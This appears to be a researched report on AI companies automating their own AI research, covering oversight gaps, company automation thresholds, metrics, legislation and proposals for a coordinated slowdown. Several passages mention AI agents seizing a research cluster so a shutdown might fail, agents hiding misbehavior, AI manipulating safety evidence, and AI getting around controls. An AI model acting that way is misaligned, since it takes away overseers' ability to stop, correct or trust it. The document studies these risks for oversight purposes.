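
### What people would need to control

If the team training a model for tax questions handed the daily work to agents, it would still have to control some things. The table lists these and how the team might lose control of them without deciding to give it up.

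| What people control | In the tax-model project | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Decide that the model must apply month-end rules correctly, and what would prove it | Agents set so many smaller goals that nobody compares them with the original one |
| Permissions | Give agents invented test accounts, but not customers' accounts or the internet | Staff grant broad access to avoid constant requests |
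| Compute | Limit how many chips agents may use without asking | One approved job starts many others |
| Changes to the agents | Approve new tools, instructions, evaluators and training data | Agents propose more changes than people can read |
| The power to stop | Shut down the agents from a system they can't alter | Too much other work depends on the agents |

The July incident at OpenAI shows why the ability to shut down AI agents needs its own protection. Agents gained control of a cluster of research computers, and a shutdown command that runs through a cluster they control might fail. A company can also become too dependent on its agents to shut them down. If Claude writes over 90% of a company's code, shutting down the agents would halt most engineering, and staff who hadn't read the code for a year might struggle to take over.

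Nor does approving a change amount to controlling it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. An engineer who approves a change to an evaluator that she can't follow is exercising control, but not informed control. The paper focuses on the oversight gap:

gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

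Automation could widen or narrow this gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. But agents also produce more work to check, and people who no longer handle the code lose the knowledge they need to check it. A company may also have enough reviewers and still skip reviews to save time or money.

In documents filed before listing its shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's work (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the November 2 version, the company wrote that it has no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. This describes the company's current plans, which it can change. Anthropic is also considering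 a policy change to preserve human control (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*).

### How companies define dangerous automation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined how much automation of AI research would call for stronger safeguards. The table compares the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, with those in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

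| Company and level | Definition | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | More security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
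| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Stronger protection against theft and a documented case for safety, including for large internal deployments |
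| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same kinds of measures |

A company that made two years of progress in one year could reach Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but OpenAI's speed test for Critical requires five times the old pace. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither of the company's levels as reached. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing a threshold by late 2027.

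OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table that calls for a halt. Once its threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. Every leading developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that no insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models have no dangerous goals, whether trained in deliberately or by accident. By then AI may be producing much of the evidence, so Anthropic wants reviewers to consider whether the AI has manipulated that evidence.

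Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't. Under its earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment that remains unconditional at the automated-research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's public safety roadmap. Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments, though it will grade its progress in public. The threshold therefore requires more safety work from the company but doesn't limit how fast it develops AI.

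### A close call in August

Anthropic first had to apply the July definition in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which put the company's acceleration below a factor of two. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating than before because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

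METR, which had seen the private version, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how to report a close call. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold, which is compatible with thinking it plausible that they had.

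Anthropic's position then changed within weeks. On October 26, it warned investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it might soon meet its threshold. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined from its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models that the threshold was met.

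The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, had already concluded on November 6 that Anthropic was past the threshold. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It said it was still evaluating the implications. On December 2, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current.

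### Why a speed-up makes a difficult threshold

A doubling of progress is much more than a doubling of what researchers get done. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of

3 × 3 = 9.

Two years of ninefold gains multiply to 81, so at double the pace a company would gain 81-fold in one year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years of progress at the usual threefold a year (3 × 3 × 3).

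The measured speed-up also depends on the reference period. Suppose a capability index now rises by 19 points a year. Google DeepMind compares the current pace with the average from 2020 to 2024, so if that was 8 points a year, progress is 2.4 times as fast. OpenAI compares it with 2024 alone, and if the index rose by 10 points that year, progress is 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic compares it with the fastest stretch before AI contributed much, which must span at least three generations of models. If the index rose by 12 points a year in that stretch, progress is 1.6 times as fast.

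A company then has to work out how much of the change comes from automation. METR guesses 80% for Anthropic, while Tadepalli puts it below half. Either figure might satisfy Anthropic's definition, which only requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Benchmark evidence of a doubling arrives late, so Anthropic's definition covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. This allows an earlier warning but makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

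A company can also change its own threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July, and changed the automated-research threshold between its two risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company for disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, but expects AI companies to modify a threshold once a seemingly harmless model crosses it. Some changes are sensible, since nobody has had to define these levels before. But the company has a conflict of interest in deciding which changes are sensible, because it would bear the burden of keeping the old rule.

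### Measuring who does the work

Automation can be measured more directly than with a single speed-up figure. Chan and colleagues propose using several metrics together, because each is ambiguous by itself. The table lists five of them, with two possible interpretations of an increase in each.

| Metric | A rise could mean | It could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff | Agents are replacing people | Chips have become more expensive |
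| Share of researchers' time spent checking AI's work | People are supervising more closely | The work needs more correction |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | AI is choosing what the company builds | Staff are asking it for second opinions |
| Faults that a later audit finds in approved work | Reviewers are missing more | Auditors are looking harder |
| Incidents in which AI gets around its controls | Agents have become less trustworthy | Monitoring has improved |

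Chan and colleagues would worry if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of faults in its work rose together. Suppose agents choose 10 of the tax model's 40 training datasets in spring and 30 in fall. Later audits find two bad choices among the 10 and six among the 30. The agents' error rate is 20% both times, but three times as many bad datasets reach the model in fall.

Companies could start with figures that are easy to collect, such as research headcount and how they divide their compute. Audits of past oversight would take the most effort, but they are the most direct test of whether people still catch mistakes. The paper also recommends that companies track whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. That comparison is difficult because agents may hide misbehavior, which would make safety work look more successful than it is.

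Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. This could help with the problem METR met at Anthropic, because a regulator could see evidence that a company would not show its competitors. The public would then rely on the regulator's judgment instead of the company's.

*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for better indicators of automated AI research. It also warns that experts' assumptions differ so much that the same data may fit opposite forecasts, so more data might not settle their disagreement.

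OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Such a law would have to specify what companies must count, since readers can't tell from a total like OpenAI's agent-workdays who made the decisions. Companies that could choose their own metrics would probably keep publishing the ones that are easy to collect.

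### What the law requires in December 2026

Three major proposals in the US Congress would regulate the most advanced AI, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This approval would come late in a feedback loop, because a company may use a model to build its successor for months before releasing either one.

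The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator enforcing such a limit would still have to choose an index and a reference period. But if the limit applied to the pace itself, the regulator would not have to prove that AI had caused the acceleration, which is one of the problems Anthropic faces.

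Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would not take effect until mid-2028, after OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already covers the internal use of AI models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require anyone to approve a model or slow development.

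The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. According to Anthropic's McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If his count includes all the training that the law counts, those models fall outside the definition, although some advanced the frontier. A limit based on training compute can therefore miss the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement, because automated research can produce better algorithms that reduce the compute needed for training.

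The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. But these duties generally apply only to models placed on the EU market. The Act's introductory text exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that helps build a company's next product counts as essential to that product.

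### The case for slowing down together

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that institutions and alignment research can catch up. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A coordinated pause would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic says one company could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which company is in the lead.

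Verifying compliance is the hardest part of limiting the pace of development. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continued while others paused could gain the lead. Anthropic points out that countries have built verification systems before, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that these took decades.

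One reply is that inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. If inspectors had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret program, their chance of finding it within a year would be

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

This holds only if each month offers a fresh chance. A site that inspectors don't know exists could escape every time.

An agreement could also fail even if everyone complied, if it covered the wrong activity. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. A pause on the largest training runs would leave companies free to use their chips to test better algorithms. To slow the feedback loop, the agreement would probably also have to limit compute for experiments and agents. That compute is harder to inspect because the same data centers serve customers.

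Competition gives companies a reason to keep going even if they would prefer a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. He also notes that Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the rest of its plan for pacing development to apply across the industry.

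A company may sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and that stopping alone would achieve little. But this position is also convenient, because the company can support a slowdown in principle and keep going as long as one rival refuses. A joint slowdown could also protect the companies already in the lead. Brinsa reports that in September, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

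Doubts about a company's motives for proposing a slowdown are a good reason to examine the terms, but they don't show that a slowdown would be a mistake. Outsiders could ask what the company would give up. If it promised to cap its internal experiments once named rivals did the same, and to let a regulator inspect the records, that would be much stronger evidence of good faith than general support for coordination.

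Anthropic has since acted on its own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced a pause on November 30 in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures can keep up. Keeping a model from the public reduces the chance that customers misuse it, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research. If it did, its feedback loop could continue while outsiders had less opportunity to test the new models.

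Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
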